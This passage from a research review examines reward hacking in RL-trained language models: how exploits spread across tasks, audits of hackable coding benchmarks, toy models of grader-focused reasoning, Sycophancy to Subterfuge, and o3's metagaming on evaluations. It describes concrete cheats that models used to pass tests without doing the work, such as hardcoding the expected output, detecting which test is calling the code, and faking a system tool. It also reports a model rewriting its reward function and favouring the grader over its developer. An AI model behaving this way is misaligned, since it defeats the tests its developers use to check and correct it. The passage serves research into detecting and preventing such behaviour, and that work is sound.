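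*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) similarly distinguishes general hacks from task-specific ones. General hacks, such as editing the grader or inventing a file of results, would work on almost any task. Task-specific hacks exploit how one task measures success. In one language-modelling task, for example, the reward stops rising once the model's error is low enough, so an agent can stop training at that point and present this as efficiency.

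Training can strengthen a general exploit even if it doesn't work on every task. But suppose the graders for only 10 of 100 coding tasks accept the trick with the equality method, and the overall pass rate is 60%. If the model uses the trick equally often on every task, only 10% of its uses are accepted, so W is 0.1. That is well below the pass rate, so training weakens the trick.

But suppose the model can partly recognise the flawed tasks, and uses the trick in half of its attempts on those ten and in 1% of its attempts on the other 90. In a round with one attempt per task, it would use the trick an average of 5 times where it works and 0.9 times where it doesn't. W is then about 0.85, so training strengthens the trick until the pass rate reaches about 85%, again assuming that all tasks have the same pass rate and affect each other equally. Training can therefore strengthen an exploit that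 it would have removed if the model were worse at recognising the flawed tasks.

The condition also shows the effect of a habit's losses, whereas the invariance argument included only its gains. A fixed exploit loses reward wherever the grader rejects it, and with shared parameters those losses spread across tasks, as the gains do. Training on sound tasks therefore discourages particular exploits, even exploits of other tasks.

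Correctly graded tasks can penalize a specific trick, but they don't penalize a model for working out what the grader will accept, because on those tasks such a model gives the right answer. If ten tasks each have a different, unrelated flaw, training may eliminate each separate trick while still rewarding a model that can discover all ten. Many unrelated flaws could therefore produce less cheating at first than one shared flaw, yet give more of an advantage to a model that studies its grader. Removing only the shared flaw would stop the easiest cheating but leave the flaws that reward studying the grader.

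Li and colleagues' model could not have shown such an effect. It had no representation of a checker, and the researchers had planted the wrong answers in it before reinforcement learning began. Each answer was two digits long, so a shared error was an identical string rather than a common method of cheating. They also tested the model only on its training questions. The experiment shows how training can spread one wrong response across questions, but not whether a model would look for flaws in new environments.

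Most laboratory studies resemble the version of this experiment in which the grader accepts a wrong answer on every question. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* notes that earlier work generally used only one to three distinct exploits, and describes a more varied collection in which a model can't simply memorise every hack.

Li and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain some of the conflicting results on language models. The coding tests that Zhang studied had flaws specific to each task, and the share of rewarded programs that were wrong stayed flat in two families of models and fell in a third. Khalifa and colleagues' exploit worked on every puzzle and spread in some models. But the studies differ in other ways. Zhang's wrong programs looked like honest attempts, whereas rewriting a test is a recognisable strategy. Llama-3.1-8B also almost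 never cheated on the puzzles, so a flaw that every task shares isn't enough for an exploit to spread. W measures where a model uses an exploit, and it has no effect if the model hardly ever uses the exploit.

The flat share that Zhang found also matches the filter better than the strong suppression in the small multiplication model. Li and colleagues propose estimating W from Zhang's released attempts, which would show whether the condition predicts what happens to wrong programs in a real language model.

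## How many grades are wrong in real coding environments

The researchers planted the grading mistakes in the arithmetic and multiplication experiments themselves, so they knew how common the mistakes were. Real coding environments contain mistakes that nobody planned, so auditors have to search for them. They have counted tasks whose tests accept wrong work, tasks whose tests reject correct work, and wrong programs among the attempts that passed. None of these counts equals the disagreement rate q, because a mistaken grade adds to q only if a model could obtain it on purpose and would earn less by working honestly.

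Most audits cover benchmarks, which developers use to measure finished models. A flaw in a benchmark distorts a model's score, but it affects what the model learns only if developers train on the same tasks or on tasks with similar flaws.

### Tests that accept wrong work

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) used a language model to attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repair tasks from open-source projects. Rajan showed the model the issue, the tests, and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, which the prompt labelled as the answer not to give. The model then proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue.

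Rajan ran the patches that the attacker was confident in and compared each one that passed with the reference fix, first as text and then by behaviour. To compare behaviour, another model wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan counted a task as hackable only if a passing patch gave a different result from the reference on at least one input.

Claude Sonnet 4 got such a patch through on 11 of the 49 tasks, or 22.4%. The first version of the audit reported 28.6%, and Gupta and Joshi still give 28.5% in their survey. Rajan lowered the figure after finding that, on three of the 14 tasks originally counted, the only passing "exploits" were essentially the reference fix. Some of the remaining exploits are blatant cheats. One patch to the web framework Django returned the literal text that the test expected, whatever the input. Another, to an astronomy library, checked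 which function had called it and behaved correctly only inside two particular tests.

The rate depends heavily on the attacker and on what counts as wrong:

| Attacker | Saw part of the reference fix | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input that the issue describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | yes | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (three runs) | yes | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (three runs) | no | 32.0% | 10.2% |

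The last column is stricter because a patch that differs from the reference only on other inputs may be a valid alternative. The last row is closest to training because the attacker, like a model in training, didn't see the reference fix, although it did see the tests.

When Rajan withheld the reference, 31% of the passing patches that the attacker offered as exploits matched it. The model may have memorised some of these fixes. But when a fix is small, the shortest way to pass the tests is often to do the task, even for a model instructed to cheat.

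In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,968 command-line tasks from five agent benchmarks. They told three frontier models to pass each task's checks without doing the task, and showed them only the instructions. A language model then judged whether each passing attempt was a cheat or a real solution, and classed 75% of the 4,848 passing attempts as cheats. On this basis, 323 tasks (16%) were hackable. The researchers checked the first 49 of these by hand and found no false alarms.

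One task was to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. The checks relied on a standard program that lists the available resolutions, so an agent could pass by replacing that program with a script that printed the three expected lines. Similar tricks worked on other tasks, and exploits that work on many tasks can reinforce each other, as Li and colleagues found with their multiplication model.

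There is less evidence about training environments. Rajan sampled 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection that developers use to train coding agents, and could test 16 of them properly. Between two and four of those were hackable (12% to 25% of a very small sample), depending on how one reads the incomplete records of the exploits.

A hackable task doesn't necessarily favour cheating. Rajan found that, across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, the average pass rate was 63.5% on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack and 25.7% on the others. Hackable tasks therefore tend to be easier, so even an exploit that always worked would raise the average reward on them by at most 36.5 points.

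### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. The auditors chose tasks where they expected trouble, so this is not the error rate for the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks they found are about 16% of the benchmark's 500, which is a minimum because other tasks may have the same fault.

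The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that only about 5% to 10% of tasks in the whole benchmark are invalid. It notes that a looser criterion would bring the estimate closer to 5%, so the two figures may differ partly because the reviewers applied different standards.

OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the tasks came from real software projects and could be too strict, too vague or misleading. Not every broken task rejects correct work, so 30% is best read as an upper estimate of how many do. The Decoder also mentions the opposite problem, that some models had copied solutions from the projects' saved histories.

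These false negatives add to q only when the model can guess the extra requirement, as happened in some attempts with the wording of the pandas warning.

Mathematical checkers also tend to reject correct work, but usually for less troubling reasons. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct and had been rejected mostly because of differences in language, formatting or notation. A model that learns to write 0.5 instead of 1/2 passes such a checker without doing the mathematics any worse. These cases count towards q by definition, but they give the model little reason to neglect the intended task.

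Repairs that remove false positives can also create false negatives. Rajan had a language model write new tests to block the exploits, but 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result failed on the reference fix, so adding them unchecked would have caused correct solutions to fail. To prevent this, Zhong and colleagues have a separate model attempt the task honestly after each repair and keep the repair only if that attempt passes.

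### Wrong work in real training data

Attack rates show what is possible on a task, so Rajan also checked what models had actually submitted. One source was SWE-smith, whose developers had published 5,016 attempts they used to train a coding agent. They kept only attempts whose patches passed the tests, so the tests worked as a reward even though the agent learned by imitation.

Rajan compared 873 of these patches with the reference fixes, one per task, leaving out patches whose text matched the reference. Of these, 169 (19.4%) gave a different answer from the reference on an input that the issue described. Many of the differences were harmless, such as a different ordering of results. A language model reviewed all 169 and judged 60 to be wrong, or 6.9% of the 873. Across two model reviews, the rate was 6.4% counting only patches that both judged wrong and 10.5% counting patches that either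 judged wrong, but no person checked the verdicts.

The same method gave 5.4% for attempts in R2E-Gym and 2.3% for a newer collection, Open-SWE-Traces. These rates are far below the attack rates, partly because nobody had told these agents to cheat.

Only some wrong patches are exploits. Some patches in SWE-smith were clearly aimed at the tests, such as one that recognised the random numbers used in testing and looked up the answers in a table. Another SWE-smith patch loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have loaded, which could have been an oversight. Seven of the nine wrong patches in Open-SWE-Traces were incomplete fixes or broke something else. The other two passed because the tests checked only unrelated work, so a patch could pass without addressing the issue.

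*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for training coding agents with reinforcement learning, reports the same mixture of flaws. Some agents took shortcuts that exposed grading information, and some faults made the reward independent of what the agent did. The developers hid the project's history while the agent worked, restricted network access in a way the agent could not control, and packaged everything the tests needed so that grading did not depend on the internet.

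Such flaws also occur outside repair tasks. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 147 environments. The reward hacks they list include leaked reference answers, solutions that an agent could recover from its surroundings, and lookup tables.

### Why an audit can miss what training finds

An audit usually grades a fixed set of answers, but a model's answers change as it trains. Suppose a model finds an exploit in one of every 1,000 attempts at a task. An audit of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of including the exploit. A training run with 800 attempts at the same task has a 55% chance of finding it at least once, even if the model gets no better at finding it.

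Zhong and colleagues give an example from KernelBench, where the reward depends on how much faster a program runs than a reference version. An attacker that could read the grader's code slowed down the reference version and recorded a 93,862-fold speedup. No attacker found this trick in 49 attempts without access to that code, so auditing those attempts would not have revealed it, even though it was available in all of them.

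Gupta and Joshi point to a related effect outside training, where one grader without a reference answer caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. They conclude that fixed audits may understate how many exploitable false positives a trained model would produce, though they add that nobody has measured this directly in reinforcement learning.

Audits can also overstate the problem. Rajan's attackers were told to cheat and could see the tests, and Zhong and colleagues counted a task as hackable if any attempt succeeded. A model in training might find the same exploit too rarely for training to favor it over honest work.

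### A weak judge and a leaky test suite

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked a grader's mistakes through training in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their models answered medical and scientific questions, and a judge model checked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge marked as met.

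One study compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, by measuring how often each agreed with a panel of three frontier models. The weak judge agreed on 76% of the science criteria and 83% of the medical ones, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of each.

Every 25 updates, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and measured how many of these credits all three panel members rejected:

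| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

The weak judge was the same model throughout, so the increase came from changes in the answers. Before training, the judge wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria. That percentage has a different base from those in the table, but it would have been little help in predicting what happened. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge scored highest at update 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by update 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

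The model could benefit from ordinary grading mistakes. The judges often credited an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, stayed on topic without making the required claim, or implied something it should have stated. The strong judge made the same types of mistake in similar proportions, but about one-seventh as often.

A better judge also can't correct a poor rubric. Gupta and Joshi found that even after a model was trained with a strong judge, models comparing answers without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. If the designers wanted good answers rather than high rubric scores, these cases also count as disagreements.

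Zhang obtained a very different result with programming tests. The experiment used 250 short Python tasks, each with about three original tests and about 105 automatically generated ones. One group of models trained on the original, leaky tests, and the other on only the generated tests. Everything else was the same, including the tasks and the computing budget. Zhang preregistered the main analysis.

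The leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On held-out tasks, which Zhang always graded with the extra tests, the models trained on the leaky tests were 0.20 points worse after 400 updates. The upper bound on the difference was 0.75 points, half the 1.5 points Zhang had set as the largest acceptable loss.

Zhang could confirm only about 48% of the false positives as wrong code, so part of the inflation came from quirks in the test suites. The rest was real, but the untrained models were already making the same mistakes. An audit of 16 answers per task before training therefore predicted quite well which tasks would later reward wrong programs (a rank correlation of 0.80). A fixed audit works best in cases like this, where the errors don't depend on what the model learns later.

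The two studies' different results fit the idea that grading flaws shared across many tasks do more damage than flaws specific to one task. A vague, broad answer can win undeserved credit from a lenient judge on thousands of questions, while an incorrect program that passes three weak tests usually helps with only one task. The models also differed in size. Zhang's had at most 1.5 billion parameters and may have been too weak to work out what a test leaves unchecked, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues saw the same pattern in medical training at 7, 14 and 32 billion. Neither study shows which difference mattered more.

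### From audit figures to a range for q

A rough estimate of q has to combine the audit figures with guesses about what a model in training could do. For a curriculum of coding tasks like the audited ones, one simple formula is

q ≈ h·s·f + r·v.

The first product covers loopholes, where h is the share of tasks on which an attacker can get wrong work accepted, s is the share of those loopholes that the model could use reliably, and f is the share of tasks with such usable loopholes on which the model's honest attempts sometimes fail. The second product covers correct work that the tests reject, where r is the share of tasks with this fault and v is the share of those on which the model could guess what the tests require. Adding the two products assumes that no task has both faults.

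| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| h, tasks with a loophole | 8% | 16% | 32% |
| s, loopholes the model can use dependably | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| f, honest attempts sometimes fail | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| r, tasks that reject correct work | 5% | 16% | 30% |
| v, requirements the model can guess | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| **Estimated q** | **0.9%** | **10%** | **41%** |

The values for h and r come from audits. The low h is Rajan's result for DeepSWE, a newer benchmark on which 9 of 112 tasks were hackable. The middle h is the rate Zhong and colleagues found, and the high h is Rajan's rate for the stronger attacker without the reference fix. The low r comes from Epoch AI, and the middle and high r come from OpenAI's audits, with every broken task in SWE-bench Pro counted as rejecting correct work. The values for s, f and v are guesses.

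The value of q depends most on s, the guess about the model's skill. With the other guesses at their middle values, raising s from 10% to 90% raises q from about 5% to 16%. The choice of audit matters almost as much, because moving h across its range changes q from 7% to 17%. The guess about f matters least, and in practice f may be close to 100%, because developers often drop tasks that a model always passes.

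The training data suggest that models use far fewer loopholes than they could. Roughly 2% to 7% of passing attempts were wrong patches, and if one in ten of those was a deliberate exploit, exploits made up only 0.2% to 0.7% of passing attempts. q could still be 10%, because it also counts loopholes that the model hasn't tried, but the middle value for s seems too high for those agents.

Including other kinds of task in training could lower the overall rate of wrong grades. If coding tasks made up a third of a curriculum and all the other tasks were graded correctly, the middle estimate would fall to about 3% and the low estimate to 0.3%. In the earlier calculation with invented values, a q of 0.3% was about forty times the threshold when a motive grew in proportion to its advantage, but less than a third of the threshold under plain policy gradient.

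## Whether attention to the grader spreads across many environments

The earlier calculation of the minimum q assumed that a model's motive is the same everywhere, so a faulty coding test would change its motive for writing sonnets as much as its motive for coding. In practice, a habit learned on coding tasks might stay there or carry over only partly to other tasks. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 post that builds on the behavioral selection model, describes this carry-over with a mathematical toy model. The post's hypothesis is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

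### Skill gap, learnability and transfer

The toy model sorts attempts into two groups, those in which the AI reasons about how to get reward and acts on it, and all the others. The expected reward in environment *i* is then

R_i = p_i·s_i + (1 − p_i)·l_i.

Here p is the chance that the model reasons about the grader, s is its average reward when it does, and l is its average reward when it doesn't. The post calls l the local skill, because it comes from habits that help in one environment and may be useless elsewhere. The skill gap is s − l. Suppose a model passes 60% of repair tasks when it thinks about what the hidden tests check and 50% when it doesn't. The skill gap is then 0.1, and if the model thinks about the tests in 1% of attempts, its expected reward is 0.501.

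Training changes all three quantities. The equations below are reconstructed from the post's verbal description, and the originals may differ in detail. They assume that each quantity moves in whichever direction raises the expected reward. Logit(x) is the log-odds, ln(x/(1 − x)), and the sums run over all environments *j*.

- change in logit(p_i) = a_p · Σ C_ij · p_j(1 − p_j)(s_j − l_j)
- change in logit(s_i) = a_s · Σ C′_ij · p_j · s_j(1 − s_j)
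- change in logit(l_i) = a_l · Σ C″_ij · (1 − p_j) · l_j(1 − l_j)

Reasoning about the grader becomes more common where it gets more reward than the alternative, and less common where it gets less. Each skill improves only through practice, so a model that reasons about the grader in 1% of attempts gets little practice at it. The learnabilities a_p, a_s and a_l determine how fast each quantity responds to training. The transfer coefficients C, C′ and C″ determine how much an update in environment *j* carries over to environment *i*, much as shared parameters carried a wrong answer from one multiplication question to another.

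The post states its simplifying assumptions: training runs on all environments in parallel, transfers add up linearly, practice at one skill never improves the other, and the model could reach the maximum reward with either kind of reasoning.

### How many environments it takes

Suppose that reasoning about the grader always earns the full reward, so s is 1, while local skill starts at 0.5. Suppose also that there are *n* identical environments with equal learnabilities, and that the tendency to reason about the grader transfers fully between them while local skill doesn't transfer at all. The sum in the equation for p then has *n* equal terms and the one for l has a single term. Dividing one equation by the other removes time and gives an exact relation between the start and the end of training:

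F(p_end) − F(p_start) = n · [F(l_end) − F(l_start)], where F(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)) − 1/x.

If training stops when local habits earn 99% of the reward, F(l) has risen from −2 to about 3.59, a change of 5.59. For attention to the grader to spread from 1% of attempts to half of them, F(p) must rise from about −104.6 to −2, a change of 102.6. This requires at least 102.6/5.59, or about 18.4, environments, which rounds up to 19.

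| How often the model reasons about the grader at the start | Environments needed before it does so in half of attempts |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2 |
| 1% | 19 |
| 0.1% | 180 |
| 0.01% | 1,792 |

Making the reasoning ten times rarer raises the requirement about tenfold, which gives a nearly straight line when both axes are logarithmic. This is the main result of *Physics of RL*, which calls the smallest sufficient number of environments the critical diversity. The post finds a roughly straight line when there is a positive skill gap at the start and local skills hardly transfer. (The steepness of the line in the table belongs to this worked case.)

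More environments help reasoning about the grader spread because each one starts with its own skill gap. The model has to learn each environment's local habits from scratch, but its tendency to reason about the grader has already grown through training on the others. With only one environment, local skill would reach 99% while reasoning about the grader rose from 1% to 1.06% of attempts.

The post also reports simulations of environments that differed in their starting values and in how similar they were to one another. Adding environments still favoured reward-seeking, as long as it had a skill advantage on average and transferred no worse than direct skill. The simulations can't show how many environments a real training run would need, because the distances between environments were rescaled to keep the critical diversity in a convenient range.

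The straight line depends on how training treats rare behaviour. The factor p(1 − p) in the equation for p makes a rare way of thinking become common slowly, as plain policy gradient did in the earlier calculation of thresholds for q. Without that factor, three environments would be enough even if the model started by reasoning about the grader only once in a million attempts.

Real training provides some evidence for this equation. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a language model from the company Reflection, uses an equation of the same form to forecast how common a behaviour will become. The model's developers measured the behaviour's frequency and its advantage in reward before reinforcement learning began, and predicted whether training would amplify or suppress it. A companion equation for the reward, fitted on one run, predicted the gains in 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79.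 But predicting whether a behaviour will become more or less common requires only the sign of its advantage, so these predictions about behaviour are a weak test of the factor p(1 − p). Neither equation includes transfer between environments.

### When every grade is right

If all grades are right, q is zero and the intended work can earn the full reward. Reasoning about the grader may still start with a skill gap in its favor, for example because it helps the model interpret a vague request. But the gap closes as the model gets better at the intended work, so grader reasoning has to become common before then. Whether it does depends on which skill the model learns faster and which transfers better.

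Grader reasoning can also prevail when the model starts out equally good at reasoning about the grader and about the intended task, if it learns grader reasoning much faster. A model that reasons about the grader in 1% of attempts practises task reasoning 99 times as often. For the two skills to improve equally fast, the model must learn about 99 times as much from each attempt at grader reasoning, or grader reasoning must transfer fully across about 99 environments while task reasoning improves only in the environment where it is practised.

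The toy model has no variable for wrong grades, so it needs an addition to cover them. Its local skill includes everything the AI does without thinking about the grader, even exploits learned by rote. An AI that hardcodes test answers out of habit therefore counts as "not reward-seeking", just like one that repairs the software properly.

One reader raised a similar point with the example of an AI whose reward depends on a user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The AI might encourage the user to exercise, force the user to exercise, or seize control of its own reward signal. The reader asked whether the post meant to separate the last outcome from the other two. The author replied that even an AI that encourages exercise could be a reward-seeker, and that the post was distinguishing taking actions that happen to earn reward from thinking about the grading process in order to earn it. The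 reader objected that this mixed up two questions, whether an AI plans ahead and whether it treats the grading process as something it can change.

To apply the toy model to intended task completion, l has to stand for honest work only. The average reward for honest work is then at most 1 − qg, where g is again the reward gap on the disagreeing episodes. The skill gap therefore never falls below qg, and reasoning about the grader eventually takes over if it carries no penalty. The reconstructed equation for p then gives the same threshold as the earlier policy-gradient calculation, with T as the total training across all environments. Spreading a fixed amount of training over more environments would not lower that threshold, so curriculum variety matters most when q is close to zero and grader reasoning has limited time to spread.

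### A general habit of doing what was asked

The worked case compared reasoning about the grader with a weak alternative, a set of habits that the model has to relearn in every environment. A general disposition to do what was asked could also transfer between environments, which was Turner's point about broad training. One reader objected similarly to *Physics of RL*, noting that arithmetic generalizes well and is not reward-seeking.

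This omission matters in the reconstruction. If doing what was asked transfers between environments as well as reasoning about the grader does, both sides of the relation above gain a factor of *n*, which cancels. Grader reasoning then rises from 1% to 1.06% of attempts whether there is one environment or a thousand. Even if doing what was asked transfers only a tenth as well, adding environments can never give grader reasoning more than a tenfold relative advantage. The advantage required when grader reasoning starts at 1% is 18.4-fold, so no number of environments is enough.

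The cancellation is exact only when all environments are alike. When they differ, the model may start out reasoning about the grader a lot in a few of them, and this reasoning may then spread to the rest. A larger collection is more likely to contain such environments.

Ordinary skills can also transfer better when training is more varied. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) measured how far agents fell short when they moved from one set of tasks to another. In one control problem, the gap shrank from about −0.95 after training on a single task to about −0.5 after training on 1,000, where 0 means no gap. Those agents were not language models, but it seems unwise to assume that transfer of task skill stays fixed near zero over a long curriculum.

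*Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* argues that when training objectives keep changing, a single disposition persists if it satisfies all of them. If the objectives conflict, a model that can tell the environments apart may learn a separate policy for each, while in a model that can't, each phase of training partly overwrites the last. On a curriculum with sound grades, doing what was asked would satisfy every objective and so persist. Exploitable environments would create a conflict, and a model that recognized them could learn to make exceptions there.

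If two general motives earn the same reward and transfer equally well, the one that is more common at the start should come to dominate, as in the model by Rad and colleagues. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* adds that early luck can reverse this outcome when few attempts are sampled. Geodesic also modelled a task that honest attempts complete 80% of the time and a hack always passes. If the hack starts out rare enough, the model first learns to work honestly, but with enough training it switches to the hack. A strong initial disposition towards honest work delays this switch but doesn't prevent it, at least when thinking about the hack carries no penalty.

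Another reader of *Physics of RL* wanted the toy model to include the extra work of reasoning about the grader. If this reasoning lets an AI avoid learning hundreds of separate skills, it may win simply because it takes less work overall. But if the AI needs all those skills anyway, the reasoning adds work and brings little benefit. Coding seems closer to the second case, since guessing what the tests check doesn't write the program. The author had considered a variant in which the model's local skill also helps when it reasons about the grader, but not the other way round. Reward-seeking wins more easily in that variant, though it doesn't include the extra work.

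A reader who had worked with the behavioral selection model liked the idea of learnability but doubted that it necessarily favours reasoning about reward. An AI might think of the most effective strategy sooner if its drives are specific to one context. An AI driven to make the program run correctly, for example, may think of better next steps than one driven to score well.

More varied training therefore does not reliably produce either goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) likewise argues that simply widening the training distribution does not separate reward-seekers from models that share the designers' intentions.

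### Exploits that carry over

Several experiments have measured how far exploiting one kind of task spreads to another. In the best known, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a curriculum of increasingly gameable tasks. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the curriculum as running from simple specification gaming to manipulation of the reward itself. Training on the early tasks increased gaming on the later ones. After the full curriculum, the model sometimes (in well under 1% of attempts) rewrote its own reward function, which it had never been trained to do. Retraining it not to game the early tasks made this rarer but did not eliminate it.

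Later experiments found much higher rates between closer tasks. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%, though nothing in the training rewarded sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised the gaming of code from 4.2% to 28.3%. Qwen3-8B, one of the models that Khalifa and colleagues trained on number puzzles, was also tested on separate programming problems. It cheated in 3% of its passing solutions after imitating the examples and in 17% after reinforcement learning.

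These figures show that gaming carries over, but not what carries over. If one motive directed at the grader produced all the gaming, a detector trained on one kind might be expected to recognize the others. The detectors in *Adversarial Reward Auditing* transferred fairly well between sycophancy and padding answers, with scores of 0.75 to 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. They scored only 0.55 to 0.62 between either of these and gaming code. The weaker transfer to and from code suggests separate habits, although a single motive could also take such different forms that a detector misses it.

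Behaviour learned in some training tasks can spread to other settings even when no exploit is involved. Beam's developers trained the model on tasks that required it to ask a simulated user follow-up questions. It then began asking unnecessary questions in other conversations, and they had to add penalties to stop it. A tendency to think about graders could spread in the same way, and some models show it in many settings. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that reasoned at length about the environment's real purpose in nearly any interaction.

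*SimHack* comes closer to measuring the toy model's transfer coefficients. It records 325 training runs on programming problems and introduces a simulator in which each attempt at one problem can change the model's behaviour on all the others. The simulator was fitted to ten runs of a small model and used to predict when a larger one would start hacking in at least half of its attempts. For each training recipe, the predicted median starting point differed from the observed one by 11.3% on average. The problems that most strongly influenced others were those where the model hardcoded answers or took similar shortcuts, even though ordinary wrong programs were more common. Each set of problems shared one loophole, so the results are about spread between similar tasks.

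Two findings in *SimHack* complicate the conclusions of *Physics of RL*. A higher rate of hacking before training did not necessarily lead to an earlier takeover, so the starting rate alone is a poor predictor of when hacking takes over. The order of the tasks also mattered, and hacking took over earlier when the easy problems came first than under many other orders. *SimHack* suggests this may be because correct attempts are rare on the hard problems at the end and so compete less with the hacks. In the toy model's terms, the skill gap opens again late in training. *Physics of RL* had also tried curricula of increasing difficulty, but its conclusions seemed to stay much the same.

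*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes one such curriculum, in which a language model was trained on 21 environments at once, including mathematics, coding, safety, chat and puzzles. Its developers removed the problems that the model already solved consistently and sorted the rest by difficulty. Training on all the environments together gave stable gains, while training on a single one made the model much worse on other benchmarks. Transfer between real environments can therefore be negative, which is another reason not to compare these 21 environments with the 19 in the worked case.

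*Physics of RL* proposes testing its predictions on language models. Researchers would first fine-tune a model to reason about the grader more often, on tasks where this gives it an advantage. They would then train it with reinforcement learning on one environment or many, and check whether a smaller initial boost is enough when there are more environments. The toy model leaves out the competing disposition to follow the designers' intentions, and the same runs could measure how well that disposition transfers.

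## OpenAI's o3 training run: siding with the grader or with the developer

OpenAI's commercial training run for o3 produced some evidence on how attention to the grader develops, although nobody designed it as an experiment. The language model, released in 2025, writes out a chain of thought before it answers. Part of its reinforcement learning aimed only at capabilities and came before any safety training. OpenAI saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, during the run, so researchers could later compare an early version with a late one.

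### Reasoning about grading grew during the run

In March 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya published an analysis of these checkpoints, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, on OpenAI's alignment blog. They use "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about grading, reward or monitoring that lies outside the scenario's story. In one impossible coding task, for example, the late checkpoint reasoned about whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its answer, and whether they would catch its workaround for the requirements.

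Metagaming became more common during the run, both on hard engineering tasks and on alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the post, a narrower kind of reasoning, in which the model notes that it may be in an alignment evaluation, rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples on the alignment evaluations, even though the training had included no alignment environments. It stayed at zero on the engineering tasks.

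Longer chains of thought don't explain the growth in metagaming. In one scenario, Log Falsification, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed. The model also didn't get significantly better at telling evaluations from real use when the researchers asked it to, so it had probably become more inclined to think about tests rather than better at spotting them.

Incentives also affected how often the model mentioned being evaluated. In one version of a quiz, the model learned that OpenAI would not deploy it if it scored above a certain threshold. Its references to being evaluated increased over training in this version, but not in one where scoring below the threshold would prevent deployment. If the model had only picked up a verbal habit of mentioning tests, the references should have increased in both versions.

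The late checkpoint also searched its surroundings for a grader more often. But a model can think about its grader and then ignore it, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya often couldn't tell from the chain of thought why the model had acted as it did. The reasoning was long, and in it the model moved between several guesses about what the environment rewarded and used "evaluation" and "training" almost interchangeably. In one scenario, the reasoning grew considerably while the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began.

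### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures behaviour instead. If a model acts on what it believes the grader rewards, changing that belief should change what it does. The method resembles moving the coin in CoinRun, except that the researchers change the model's belief about where the reward is.

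The easiest way to change a model's belief is to put a statement in the prompt. In one such test, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt showed a grader that rewarded even numbers. A late checkpoint of o3 answered 4. Prompts like this can reveal an interest in the grader, but *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* explains that they are a poor way to compare checkpoints. This is because a model that notices a conflict between its grader and its developer may recognise the prompt as a test and choose whatever it thinks the testers want.

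The results changed with the wording and layout of the prompt. The early checkpoint sided with the grader more than the late one did when the conflict appeared in some parts of the prompt, but not when it appeared in others. GPT-5.5, a later model, favoured the grader by 19 and 40 percentage points in two comparisons. After the researchers added a short tag that tends to make models think about the purpose of a task, it favoured the developer by 9 and 5 points in the same comparisons.

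The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs through training. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a model trains on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts written as if some claim were true. The model can then act on that claim even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

Most of the invented facts concerned trivial points of programming style. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a one-line comprehension or with a longer loop, and both are correct. One copy of the model trained on documents in which OpenAI's graders give higher scores to comprehensions and OpenAI's leadership wants loops. A second copy trained on documents with the two preferences reversed. Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents, half about the graders and half about the leadership. The documents never showed an AI following either preference, so the copies had no behaviour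 to imitate.

Let R be the share of a copy's programs that use comprehensions. The grader gap is then

R(grader rewards comprehensions, leadership wants loops) − R(grader rewards loops, leadership wants comprehensions).

Three imaginary models show how it works:

| Model | R in the first copy | R in the second copy | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the grader | 100% | 0% | +100 points |
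| Always follows the leadership | 0% | 100% | −100 points |
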